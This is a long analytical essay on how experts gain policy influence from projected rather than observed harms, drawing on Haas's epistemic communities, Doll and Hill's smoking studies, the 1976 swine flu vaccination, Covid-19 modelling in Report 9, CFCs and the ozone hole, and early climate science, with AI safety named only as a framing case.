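# Expert authority built on projected rather than observed harms in AI safety, nuclear strategy and climate science

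## What it means for experts to rely on harm that has not happened

Governments take advice about dangers from specialists who rely on very different kinds of evidence. Some study *observed harm*, meaning recorded damage of the sort they warn about. Others warn of *projected harm*, which they infer from a theory, a model, a trend or their own judgment before it has occurred. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI systems might cause serious damage and how to prevent it, have drawn official attention largely with projections. Nobody has seen the gravest harms they project, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI. Is their influence unusual, or have governments long listened to experts of this sort?

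When Doll and Hill (1950) investigated the rise in lung cancer in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, they could start from deaths that had already happened and that anyone could look up. The records for England and Wales listed 612 deaths from the disease in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Some writers thought that doctors had merely become better at diagnosis, and the cause was still in dispute.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) had no such register to draw on, because the war it described had not happened. The office, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, wrote it because the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations wanted abstract measures of strategic power put in terms that people could understand. The estimates it collected of American deaths in the first 30 days ranged from 20–55 million to 155–165 million. The low figures assumed an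 evacuation. Analysts who agreed on the evacuation still differed by a factor of two, mainly because they made different assumptions about how well the evacuees could shelter from fallout.

Five groups of experts differ in how much they rely on projected rather than observed harm. Epidemiologists study the causes and spread of disease, sometimes from counted cases and sometimes from models of future epidemics. Ozone and climate scientists warned that industrial gases would thin the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light, and that greenhouse gases would warm the planet. Nuclear strategists, many of them economists and physicists, worked on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. Nuclear-winter modellers calculated how much the smoke from burning cities would cool the earth. AI safety researchers work in universities, non-profit institutes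 and the companies that build *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### Haas's epistemic communities

The usual term for networks like these comes from the study of international relations. Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, defined an *epistemic community* as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. The members may come from several disciplines, but they share four things:

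- principled beliefs about what is worth protecting or promoting, which give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem, from which they work out what a given policy would achieve;
- notions of validity, meaning the group's own criteria for weighing and accepting evidence;
- a common policy enterprise, or set of practices aimed at a set of problems, in the conviction that human welfare will gain from it.

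A group needs the whole combination to be an epistemic community. Haas treats economists in general as a profession, but Keynesians can be an epistemic community because they also share values and a programme. Members of an interest group may want the same policy without sharing any understanding of cause and effect. Haas also held that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if they met anomalies that undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would not.

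That contrast is easiest to apply where anomalies can turn up. Epidemiologists who blame the wrong cause for a disease will eventually find deaths in places where their theory predicts none, but a strategist with a mistaken theory of how a nuclear war would unfold may go a whole career without seeing evidence against it.

Still, the definition does not require that the harm has occurred. Haas's examples of the uncertainty that makes leaders turn to experts included strategies for averting nuclear destruction and "hypothesized threats" to the ozone layer. Haas also thought that people who describe a problem gain particular influence when its physical signs are unclear. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, wrote that in the absence of nuclear war, leaders formed their expectations of it from the causal theories and abstract models that American arms control experts supplied. An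 Effective Altruism Forum post linking to Adler's article called these experts similar in many ways to the effective altruism community, which has supplied AI safety with much of its money and staff.

Haas argued that uncertain leaders need a description of how a social or physical process works and what an action is likely to do to it, rather than guesses about the probability of discrete events. By that standard, an account of how fallout spreads downwind is relevant expertise, but a figure for the chance of war in the next decade is not. Warnings of unprecedented harm tend to mix process and probability, so it matters which part of a warning a government acted on.

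In Haas's account, the first condition for such groups to matter is uncertainty. Leaders facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what is in their own interest, and it often takes a crisis or shock to make them break with habit and seek outside advice. Experts can sometimes cause the shock themselves with a scientific finding that reaches the news. Their influence then depends largely on access to officials, which they gain through training and reputation and keep through posts in advisory and regulatory bodies.

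Later researchers lengthened the list, and Cross (2013) collected their results in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*. Experts persuade more easily when they can reach all the top decision makers, when they shape the terms of a debate early instead of fighting over the final decision, when rival networks are less cohesive, and when their aims fit the norms of existing institutions. They also do better with respected quantitative data than with subjective qualitative evidence, and better on natural systems than on social ones. These last two conditions seem to favour experts who have measurements. A forecaster of nuclear war can produce plenty of numbers, but officials may not respect them, and the war would be a social event. Cross hypothesised that internal cohesion and professionalism matter more than the type of knowledge.

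Christensen (2020), in *Expert knowledge and policymaking*, complained that the boundaries of an epistemic community are very hard to establish without detailed evidence about what people believe, and that scholars often apply the term to groups without checking them against Haas's criteria. Adler's arms controllers were several factions that had common ground against shared rivals. Anyone who calls AI safety researchers an epistemic community therefore has to show how much they agree on beyond a shared worry.

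### Being heard and changing the decision

A group of experts has *standing* when a government consults, funds or cites it. Having standing is different from changing what the government does, and many loose claims about the power of experts come from confusing the two.

There are good reasons to separate the motive for seeking expertise from its effect. Haas observed that leaders sometimes want advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, and to share the blame with the experts if it goes wrong. They may also use statistics about a danger to defend a policy of waiting and watching. By Haas's summary, earlier studies of American science policy had found that scientists had slight and passing influence at best. But experts whom politicians consult for political protection sometimes move the policy in a direction the politicians did not intend, and Christensen likewise warned against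 inferring the effect of expertise from the motive for seeking it.

Christensen's remedy was to study influence, an actor's ability to shape a decision to fit their preferences. To trace it, a researcher establishes what the experts wanted at the outset, whether they had access to decision makers, how they argued their case, how the decision makers responded, and how closely the final decision matched the original aim. A match alone is weak evidence of influence, since a stronger party may have wanted the same thing. Haas advised looking for plausible alternatives that the experts' involvement ruled out, and comparing countries where the community was active with countries where it was not. The comparison should also cover the periods before and after the community was active, because its influence can outlast its activity. Adler and Haas (1992), in *Epistemic communities, world order, and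 the creation of a reflective research program*, concluded that this influence persists mainly through the institutions that such communities help to create.

None of this establishes whether the experts were right, and Haas was explicit that the approach concerns political influence, not the correctness of the advice. Later records will often show whether experts were right about observed harm, but forecasts of harm can remain impossible to check for decades. During that time, a group may hold office, money and attention because of such a forecast.

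### Four questions about the evidence

Dividing experts into those with observed harm and those with projected harm is too coarse. Doll and Hill had thousands of recorded deaths and still had to infer the cause. The nuclear estimates concerned a war nobody had fought, yet physicists had measured blast and radiation in weapons tests. Four questions sort the cases better:

1. Has the harm occurred?
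2. Has anyone measured the steps that lead to it?
3. Can anyone score the forecasts before it occurs?
4. Would preventing the harm destroy the test?

Whether a harm has occurred depends on how one describes it. Atomic bombs killed people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, but no two nuclear-armed states have exchanged nuclear strikes. A *precursor* is a smaller event that a theory treats as an early form of the projected harm. Precursors can be persuasive, but people need the theory to recognise one, so someone who doubts the theory will see only an unrelated accident.

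Measurements of single steps in a causal chain are *component evidence*. They can make a forecast much better than a guess, even when no one has observed the harm at the end of the chain. Suppose a harm requires five steps and experts are 90 per cent sure of each. If the steps are independent, their confidence in the whole chain should be 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. Real steps are seldom independent, and the uncertainty in one badly understood step can outweigh the uncertainty in all the others. For one hypothetical attack on city centres, with the same bombs and targets throughout, *Casualties Due to Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* gives 14 million deaths using a model of blast pressure. Using a model in which each one-megaton explosion sets off a mass fire, it gives 23, 42 or 56 million deaths for fires with a radius of 8, 12 or 15 kilometres.

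Weather forecasters can compare their forecasts with what happened every day and correct themselves. Someone who warns of a single catastrophe can't build such a record unless the same theory also yields smaller predictions that can be checked sooner. Winsberg, a philosopher of science writing about Covid-19 models, separates prediction, which concerns what will happen, from projection, which concerns what would happen under stated conditions. Warnings of future harm can rest on either. A projection can be tested only if its conditions occur, and many estimates of disaster start from a *scenario*, an assumed sequence of events that the modellers do not claim is the most likely. Even a real nuclear war would have been a poor test of the 1979 estimates unless the attack and the evacuation had resembled the assumed ones.

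### The prevention problem

Successful action can remove the very harm that would have confirmed the forecast. An invented case shows what a government loses when this happens.

An engineer tells a town that its dam is likely to burst in the spring. The townspeople think there is a 50 per cent chance that the engineer's analysis is sound. If it is sound, an unrepaired dam has an 80 per cent chance of failing; if it is mistaken, the chance is 5 per cent. If they do nothing and the dam holds, they should lower their confidence in the analysis to about 17 per cent, because the dam had a 95 per cent chance of holding if the analysis was mistaken and only a 20 per cent chance if it was sound. But suppose they repair the dam so thoroughly that it has a 99 per cent chance of holding whether or not the analysis was sound. If it then holds, their confidence should stay at 50 per cent, and an incompetent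 engineer could claim credit for the result as easily as a brilliant one.

This difficulty became familiar during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Conversation's *A strange paradox* remarked that a prophet of doom with a conscience hopes to be wrong and works to bring that about. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* describes how people who come to believe a prediction change their behaviour to get what they want, which may alter the outcome. *How Pandemic Models Perform*, by van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, argues that a model can therefore fail and succeed at once, because changing how people act may make its prediction wrong and also improve the course of the epidemic. That is a sensible way to judge a model's usefulness, but it does not help anyone decide afterwards whether the original danger was real.

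Some forecasters think the problem is overstated. One reader of *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a blog post that discusses both climate change and AI, replied that a forecaster can usually allow for the response. In the town's case, the higher the risk the engineer announces, the more the town spends and the lower the remaining risk. At some figure, perhaps 10 per cent, the announced risk and the remaining risk agree, so the engineer can announce it without undermining the forecast. That forecast is consistent, but because it includes the repairs, it does not tell the town how dangerous the dam was without them, which is what the town most needs to know when it has to pay for them. The same reader suggested treating many forecasts of catastrophe as statements about the default trajectory, the course of events if nobody responds. That seems to be what most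 forecasters mean, but it brings back the original problem, because once people respond, nobody can observe the default.

The town can recover some of the lost evidence if it plans ahead. Builders can check whether the cracks in the concrete they remove run as deep as the engineer believed. Before the repairs, the engineer can predict how fast water should seep through the dam at each reservoir level, and a sceptic can check the prediction with a gauge. Another town with a dam of the same design may refuse to pay for repairs, which would provide a comparison but put that town at some risk. If there is only one dam and the repairs begin before anyone measures anything, the argument about the engineer will probably never end.

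## Epidemiology, from counted deaths to epidemic projections

Epidemiologists have given governments some of the strongest evidence of observed harm that any profession can offer. But they must rely on projections when they advise on epidemics that have barely started. Their history shows how one profession fared with both kinds of evidence.

### Why counting deaths did not settle the cause

Smoking had become more common in Britain in the first half of the twentieth century, but so had car exhaust and dust from tarred roads. Doll and Hill thought such parallel trends could only be suggestive. Recorded lung cancer deaths had also risen much faster than tobacco consumption over the previous 25 years, though better diagnosis might explain part of the gap.

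Doll and Hill compared the smoking habits of 709 patients who had lung cancer with those of 709 patients who did not have cancer. Between April 1948 and October 1949, twenty London hospitals notified them of cancer patients, and hospital social workers asked the patients about their smoking. For each patient with lung cancer, the interviewers also questioned a cancer-free patient of the same sex and about the same age, usually in the same hospital. This design, which starts from the illness and looks back for a cause, is called a case-control study.

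Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer. The ratio of smokers to non-smokers was about 324 to 1 among the men with lung cancer, 14 times the ratio of 23 to 1 among the men without. For a rare disease, that multiple approximates the relative risk, which is the risk among smokers divided by the risk among non-smokers. The estimate is shaky because it depends on just two non-smokers with lung cancer. The amounts smoked are better evidence. Among the male smokers, 26 per cent of those with lung cancer had smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 per cent of those without. Doll and Hill's tentative relative risks rose from 6 at about 3 cigarettes a day to 26 at 20 a day and 65 at 60 a day.

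They then looked for other explanations for the association. The interviewers had known the site of the disease for all but 61 of the 1,732 patients they questioned as cancer cases, and might have nudged those with lung cancer towards higher figures. But 209 patients whom the interviewers wrongly believed to have lung cancer reported smoking about as much as the other patients without it, so the interviewers' expectations could not have produced the result. Patients with other respiratory diseases had not exaggerated their smoking, which counted against the possibility that people with bad chests did so. The patients had started smoking before they developed cancer, so the cancer could not have caused the habit.

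The remaining possibility was that some third factor led people both to smoke and to develop cancer decades later. Doll and Hill wrote only that they could not envisage one, so a sceptic could still propose an inherited trait, for example. They also reported that patients with lung cancer were no more likely than others to say that they inhaled, which did not fit with smoking as a cause. They still concluded that smoking was an important factor in producing the disease.

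### From the doctors' study to regulation

If smoking caused lung cancer, healthy smokers should go on to die of it more often than non-smokers, and researchers could test this by following both groups over time. In the early 1950s Doll and Hill sent British doctors a questionnaire about smoking and began to follow those who replied. *Epidemiological science and cancer control* gives their number as 40,701. Boyle (2005), in *Tobacco smoking and the British doctors' cohort*, called the choice of doctors ingenious because researchers could use the Medical Register and other sources to trace them until they died. In a cohort study like this, people describe their habits before they fall ill, so the illness cannot affect their answers, and researchers can measure risk directly.

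*The effect of smoking on lung cancer*, a review covering the study's 34,439 men, puts the relative risk of lung cancer at about 8 after 20 years and above 14 after more than 40. The early measurements therefore understated the effect of lifelong smoking, even though they were based on observed rather than projected harm.

In the United States, a study group set up in 1956 reviewed 16 studies from five countries and judged the relationship between smoking and lung cancer causal. The Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, issued a statement on the subject in 1957. An advisory committee to his successor produced the better-known *Smoking and Health*, the report of the US Surgeon General (1964), which has a chapter on criteria for judgment. The committee asked whether the association was consistent across studies, strong, specific to the disease, in the right order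 in time and coherent with other knowledge. No single criterion was enough. The specificity criterion has held up least well. Doll and Hill had found no link between smoking and other respiratory diseases or the other cancers they examined, but the committee already related cigarettes to many other diseases, as the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *The Landmark 1964 Surgeon General's Report on Smoking and Health* notes.

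Measured harm eventually gave epidemiologists an authority that was hard to challenge, but governments still acted slowly. Annual lung cancer deaths in the United States rose from 18,300 in 1950, the year of Doll and Hill's first paper, to just over 41,000 in 1962. Congress did not pass a law requiring warnings on cigarette packets until 1965, and cigarette advertisements stayed on American television until the start of 1971. *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005) puts the share of British men who smoked at 80 per cent in 1950 and under 30 per cent by 2005.

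### The swine flu forecast of 1976

In 1976, American epidemiologists asked their government to act before an epidemic caused deaths. A swine influenza virus had spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Sencer and Millar (2006) recalled in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that blood tests showed person-to-person infection in more than 200 recruits. In the previous two years, doctors had documented only two human infections with swine influenza viruses in the country, both in people who worked or lived close to pigs. Influenza specialists saw the small outbreak at Fort Dix as the possible start of a large one.

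They also had a supposed historical pattern. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza researcher, held that pandemics came every 11 years, and the last had been in 1968. The government's advisory committee on immunisation reviewed the findings on March 10. Within days Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), had drafted a memorandum proposing to vaccinate all Americans and asking for $134 million.

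Congress at first had little reason to protect the vaccine makers from lawsuits. Then 34 people connected with a Philadelphia hotel died of a respiratory disease. Swine flu was suspected first, but the cause was an unknown bacterium in the air-conditioning. Klein, writing for History's website, recounts that Congress agreed to indemnify the manufacturers amid renewed fear of a pandemic, and that Sencer and Millar later thought the indemnity had undermined public confidence in the vaccine.

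About 45 million people had the injection. According to Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak*, 450 of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Relias Media's *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* quotes a later government estimate of about one additional case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would account for nearly all 450 cases. Officials stopped the programme, the pandemic never came, and Sencer lost his job.

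President Ford received the vaccine in October, some eight months after the outbreak at Fort Dix. The virus could have spread through a largely unprotected population during those months but did not, so the prevention problem does not excuse this forecast. Still, a single non-event does not prove that the advisers misjudged the odds. If they had put the chance of a pandemic at 10 per cent, they should have expected no pandemic nine times out of ten. The 11-year cycle looks worse, since nearly four decades had passed without another pandemic by the time Sencer and Millar wrote. The government could also have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus appeared somewhere else. That would have lost time in a real pandemic, but it would have spared people the risks of vaccination against a disease that was no longer spreading.

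### Report 9

Early in 2020 the evidence was much stronger than it had been at Fort Dix. By March 16, when Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Report 9*, published their projections for Covid-19, 146 countries had reported cases and 6,470 people had died. The existence of the harm was not in doubt, and what they had to project was how large it would become. Their group, at Imperial College London, adapted a simulation written for influenza planning. It places simulated people in households, schools and workplaces and lets the virus pass between them. The main assumptions were these:

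- At the start, when nobody is immune, each infected person infects 2.4 others on average. This is the basic reproduction number, R0, and the modellers also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6.
- Of those infected, 0.9 per cent die. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.4 to 1.4 per cent.
- Hospitals have to admit 4.4 per cent of those infected, and 30 per cent of those admitted need critical care. Half of the patients in critical care die.
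- People who recover are immune in the short term.

The simulation projected that, without any response to the virus, 81 per cent of people would catch it and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Peak demand for critical care beds would be more than 30 times the supply. Ferguson and colleagues then compared two strategies. Mitigation would slow the epidemic by isolating the sick and their households and by keeping people over 70 apart from others. It would halve the deaths, but about 250,000 people would still die in Great Britain, and demand for beds would be at least eight times the supply. Suppression would reduce contacts throughout the population until each case produced, on average, less than one new case. For an R0 of 2.4, projected deaths over two years fell to between 8,700 and 98,000, depending on which measures the government used and when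 it triggered them.

### How the reproduction number changes the share infected

A standard equation shows roughly where the 81 per cent comes from. Suppose everyone mixes at random and a share *z* of the population catches the virus before the epidemic ends. Each of those people has infectious contact with R0 others, so the average person receives R0 × *z* such contacts in all. If the contacts fall at random, the chance of escaping every one of them is *e* to the power −R0 × *z*. The people who escape are also the share 1 − *z*, which gives

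1 − *z* = *e*^(−R0 × *z*).

For an R0 of 2.4, the solution is about 0.88. As a check, *e* to the power −(2.4 × 0.88) is about 0.12, the share left uninfected. The simulation's 81 per cent is lower because people do not mix at random. Someone who infects a whole household will spend much of the following week with people who already have the virus.

| R0 | Share infected, by the equation | Projected deaths in Great Britain with no response |
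|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 80% | 410,000 |
| 2.2 | 84% | 460,000 |
| 2.4 | 88% | 510,000 |
| 2.6 | 90% | 550,000 |

At these values the share infected changes slowly, because most people catch the virus anyway. Simulated deaths rise somewhat faster than the equation would predict, probably because more of the simulated population escapes infection at the lower values. The fatality rate matters more, because deaths are proportional to it. Its credible interval alone gives a range of about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths around the 510,000 figure.

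Small changes in the reproduction number have large effects when it is close to 1. If people halve their infectious contacts, the number falls from 2.4 to 1.2, and the equation gives 31 per cent infected instead of 88. A further cut of a fifth takes it below 1, and the outbreak dies out, at least until people resume their normal contacts. This is why Ferguson and colleagues distinguished so sharply between mitigation and suppression.

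The headline figure depended little on the complexity of the program. Great Britain had about 65 million people, and if 81 per cent were infected and 0.9 per cent of those infected died, there would be roughly 475,000 deaths. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, Ferguson (2023) told the UK's official Covid-19 inquiry that simpler models, his team's own and one from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, had given very similar results. That is good evidence against a programming error, but not against a mistaken assumption that the models shared.

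### What the projection changed

Ferguson's account of the two weeks before Report 9 is less dramatic than the newspaper coverage, which could easily have led readers to think the report caused the British lockdown. On March 3 the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) considered projections in which, in the worst case, demand for hospital beds would greatly exceed supply even with mitigation. Ferguson felt that officials were treating such figures as unlikely to come true. On March 10 he asked people from the prime minister's office whether they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like.

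At the pivotal meeting on March 13, Ferguson asked the health service's representatives whether hospitals could cope under any of the mitigation scenarios, and for the first time at a SAGE meeting they said no. The first systematic counts of hospital patients were also starting to arrive, and over the next few days they showed the epidemic was further advanced than the advisers had thought. Ferguson believes the government had essentially made its choice by March 15, the day before Report 9 came out.

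Ferguson has an obvious interest in how people remember these events, but the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, likewise found that information about the danger had been available early. In a statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, she said that all four UK governments had known of a worst case in which up to 80 per cent of people would catch the virus, and called February 2020 "a lost month". The modellers had standing throughout, but their projections seem to have changed the decision only when officials could compare them with a measured limit on hospital capacity and a rising count of patients.

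### What the later toll could not test

By the end of 2023, the British count of deaths involving Covid-19 had passed 235,000, according to NDTV's *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (2025). That is less than half the projected 510,000, but the two figures cover different conditions. The recorded deaths built up over almost four years of lockdowns, vaccines and new variants, while the projection described a single epidemic with no controls and no change in people's behaviour, which Ferguson and colleagues had called unlikely. A toll below 510,000 would be expected if the projection was sound and the response worked, but also if the projection was too high.

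Ferguson's witness statement distinguishes, much as Winsberg did, between forecasts, which rarely extend beyond a few weeks, and "what if" scenarios. The distinction is sound, but the original report blurred it with the phrase "we would predict approximately 510,000 deaths".

Estimates of lives saved also depend on projections. In June 2020, Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* reported an estimate for 11 countries, and NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) put the UK's share at 470,000. The researchers subtracted observed deaths from the number their model predicted without any interventions. Because this method assumes the model's prediction is right, the result gives people who doubt such models no reason to trust them.

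Researchers could test the components, however, with mixed results. Later studies put the fatality rate in Britain's first wave at about 1 per cent, close to the assumed 0.9. In a further statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson estimated that infections were doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March, which he described as within the range Report 9 had explored. But the reproduction number was probably nearer 2.8 to 3, above every value in the report. The team also overestimated the share of infected people who would need hospital treatment, at 4.4 per cent rather than about 3, and the time patients would spend in intensive care. Young children caught the original virus less easily than adults, so the simulation probably overstated the benefit of closing primary schools. The suppression scenarios underestimated first-wave deaths, mainly because the government acted later than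 any of them assumed, and overestimated peak demand for intensive care.

Bulgaria, which locked down early in the spring of 2020 and had largely lifted its restrictions by autumn, may be the closest available comparison. Ferguson reports excess deaths equal to 0.25 per cent of the population in November and December, and another 0.2 per cent in a second wave the following spring. The 510,000 deaths projected for Great Britain would have been nearly 0.8 per cent of its population. Bulgaria had a different health system and its second wave involved a more transmissible variant, so the comparison is not a clean test, but it does make the projection hard to dismiss as unrealistic.

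### The critics and the inquiry

Some critics thought that a scenario in which nobody reacted was unnecessary and alarmist. Ferguson replied that modellers need such a baseline to calculate what any measure achieves, and that the projection of 510,000 deaths was probably too low, since it assumed that patients could still get hospital treatment. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it does little to justify the publicity, because newspapers can print the figure without its conditions.

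The omission of spontaneous behaviour is more serious. People who see a hospital overflowing tend to stay at home whatever the government tells them. Steven Riley, a colleague of Ferguson's, had tried to include this in a paper that SAGE's modelling subgroup discussed on March 11. In his model, fear partly suppressed the epidemic and stretched it over as much as 18 months. Between 400,000 and 1.7 million people still died, because overwhelmed hospitals could not treat them. So allowing for behaviour need not make a projection less frightening. Ferguson thought past epidemics did not support such a long delay, and said modellers lacked validated ways of representing these reactions.

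Ferguson also conceded that the team had explored too few combinations of assumptions in the time available. The fatality rate was an obvious assumption to vary. CEBM's *Impact assessment of non pharmaceutical interventions NPIs to reduce COVID 19* (2020), a review from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, pointed out that the early Chinese figures had missed many cases, and that adjusting for them lowered deaths per case from 3.67 per cent to 1.4 per cent. Ferguson answered that mitigation would have overwhelmed hospitals even with a fatality rate of 0.3 per cent per infection. This seems right given the margins involved, and it means that the case against mitigation depended less on the assumed fatality rate than the projected death toll did.

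The model could not by itself support the conclusion that suppression was the only viable strategy. It projected deaths and demand for hospital beds, so it could show that a policy would fill the hospitals, but not that the alternative was worth the social and economic harm. Ferguson and colleagues had expressly left out economic and ethical consequences, while warning that the social and economic effects would be profound. In *Written Statements*, Starmer (2025), then prime minister, summarised one finding of the inquiry's November 2025 report as a lack of proper economic and social modelling in the advice.

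The inquiry itself then drew criticism for how it presented a projection. Its executive summary stated that modelling "has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after March 16 would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reported that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. In a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected more narrowly to the certainty of the wording and corrected the summary's description of the scenario. The modellers had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of March 16 a week earlier, but the summary mentioned only the lockdown.

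In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah replied for the inquiry that "established" had been "too definitive", but maintained that the finding on timing stood because it drew on all the evidence and not on one model. He may well be right, but the figure of 23,000 lives is still an estimate, even though six years of data had improved the model's inputs. It is the difference between the recorded death toll and the modelled toll of an epidemic that nobody observed.

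## Ozone and climate, where measurement caught up with prediction

Pandemic modellers in 2020 could compare their projections with hospital admissions within days, but atmospheric scientists had to wait years for comparable evidence. Eleven years passed between chemists' warning that industrial gases would destroy ozone and the first report of a large loss. Some of the first forecasts of global warming were published when the world seemed to be cooling. In both cases, measurements later confirmed much of what scientists had projected, so researchers can judge how accurate the warnings were and how much governments did before that confirmation was available.

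### From a chemical mechanism to the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, worked out what probably happens to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers then put in spray cans and refrigerators. Industry liked these gases because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason nothing near the ground removes them quickly. They barely dissolve in water, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere passes straight through them. Molina and Rowland calculated that they would last 40 to 150 years, long enough to drift up to the ozone layer. There, at heights of 20 to 40 kilometres, harsher ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

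Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom used in the first, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The cycle pauses when chlorine takes a hydrogen atom from methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, but another reaction can free the chlorine again.

Molina and Rowland had good evidence for the separate steps of their prediction. Chemists had measured the speed of the main reactions in the laboratory. The air already held roughly as much of the two main CFCs as industry had ever produced, which suggested that nothing was removing them. But nobody had observed chlorine from CFCs thinning the ozone layer. The calculation also left out chlorine reactions on the surfaces of particles at that height, about which Molina and Rowland admitted chemists knew essentially nothing.

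American officials disagreed about whether this was enough. As NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records, Oregon banned CFC sprays in June 1975, but a month later the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected an environmental group's case, citing a lack of evidence that CFCs harmed the ozone layer. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis but advised the government to postpone regulation. Two federal agencies proposed a phase-out the next month anyway.

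The ban on most CFC sprays followed in March 1978. According to the Federal Register (1993), it cut CFC use in American aerosols by about 95 per cent and eliminated nearly half of the country's total CFC consumption. The ban was fairly easy to impose. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978) noted that many producers had already switched to other propellants or to pumps, and that releases from sprays had fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. The agencies exempted some medical and industrial sprays and put off a decision on refrigerators and air conditioners.

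At that point the harm was entirely projected. A small decline would have been hard to detect because ozone varies widely with season and latitude (Rowland, 2006). The loss that later appeared was too large to miss. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply. By 1984, the ozone layer above the Halley research station was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*.

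The models had not predicted this. They represented the atmosphere as a single vertical column at 30° north and suggested that ozone would change little for at least another decade. Later critics of the treaty emphasized this failure. Ellsaesser (1997), in *Why the U.S. Should Withdraw from the Montreal Protocol*, objected that the theory could not explain the hole until its supporters added ice particles and other extras. This is fair criticism of the models, but the particles were not an arbitrary addition, since Molina and Rowland had already listed reactions on particles as a gap in 1974. The revised theory could also have been proved wrong by measurement. Some scientists thought that changing air currents had caused the hole, and others blamed nitrogen oxides produced higher up by solar activity. The solar explanation required plenty of nitrogen oxides in the hole, while the CFC explanation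 required plenty of chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations above. Research aircraft flew into the hole in August and September 1987 and found the chlorine monoxide.

That same September, the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol. The signatories would cut certain CFCs to half of their 1986 level by 1998 and freeze production of halons, a related group of chemicals, in 1992 (EPA, *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*, 1993). Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that the treaty addressed "speculative future dangers" based on theories. By his account, proof that CFCs caused the hole came in March 1988, six months after the signing.

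| Date | Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish the mechanism | CFCs in the air, no observed ozone loss |
| 1978 | US agencies ban most CFC sprays | Still no observed ozone loss |
| 1985 | Farman and colleagues report the Antarctic hole | Large observed loss, cause in dispute |
| 1987 | 23 countries sign the Montreal Protocol | Large observed loss, cause not yet proven |
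| 1988 | Scientists establish the role of CFCs | Observed loss with a known cause |

Benedick's description therefore fits the American spray ban better than the treaty. The negotiators in Montreal knew about the ozone hole, although its cause had not been proven. Governments tightened the treaty as the evidence came in, and the list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90.

But people most feared what extra ultraviolet light would do to human health. In the Heritage Foundation's *Ozone* (2007), a critic pointed out that the predicted epidemics of skin cancer had not arrived and that the treaty's supporters were congratulating themselves for it. This is the same prevention problem as with the repaired dam. But before the treaty could have much effect, CFCs built up, chlorine reached the ozone layer, and ozone fell by more than the models had projected. Someone who doubts the danger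 now has to dispute how much harm the extra ultraviolet light would have done, a much narrower question than the one regulators faced in 1978.

### Climate policy before attribution

In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C, a quantity called the *equilibrium climate sensitivity*. The panel relied on physics and early climate models because temperature records were of little use. Scientists at the time thought the world had been cooling for a few decades.

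James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, could point to recent warming when he testified to the US Senate on June 23, 1988. He said he was 99 per cent sure that the effects of man-made warming were already visible. He also presented projections of future warming from a model at his institute.

Hansen's claim involved both *detection*, which means showing that the climate has changed by more than its natural variability would explain, and *attribution*, which means showing what caused the change. Researchers can't observe an Earth without human influence, so they run climate models with only natural influences, such as volcanoes and the sun, and then with human influences added. They compare the results with the amount and pattern of observed warming. For example, a brighter sun should warm the atmosphere at all heights, while extra carbon dioxide should warm the lower atmosphere and cool the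 stratosphere.

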